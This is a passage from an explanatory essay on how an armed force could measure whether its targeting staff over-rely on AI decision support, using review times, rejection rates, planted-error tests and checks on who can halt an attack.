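An armed force could measure whether its staff depend too heavily on AI, which the Joint Staff's targeting doctrine warns against.

Review time is the easiest measure to record, because approval software can log when a reviewer opened and approved each target. The average could hide hurried reviews, so an inspector should look at the busiest hours, when they are most likely. A 20-second review leaves no time to consult a second source, though a long one doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the decision.

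The rejection rate is harder to interpret. In the invented example, careful reviewers would reject at least 30 of the 1,000 targets, and rushed ones at least 10. But a falling rate could also mean that the software had improved. To tell the difference, a force could plant known errors, such as schools or clinics labelled as depots, and measure the catch rate directly by counting how many the reviewers stop. It would have to do this in exercises, or make sure that nobody could fire at a planted target. Repeating the test at different speeds would show how much time the reviewers need.

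People can have formal authority to stop an attack but little ability to do so in practice. Inspectors could record who may put a target on hold without asking permission, how quickly the hold takes effect, how often people use it and how often a commander overrules them. A one-person civilian-harm team that planners may ignore would do badly on almost any such test. Inspectors should also check that people know what their orders will do, since the officer in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 started an attack without realising it.

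The main argument against a minimum review time is that delay can also get people killed, in attack as well as in missile defense. An attacker who pauses to check every building could give the enemy time to strike back. But a force can set different minimum times for different targets. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and satellite images had shown signs of its civilian use for years, so staff could have checked it before the war began.
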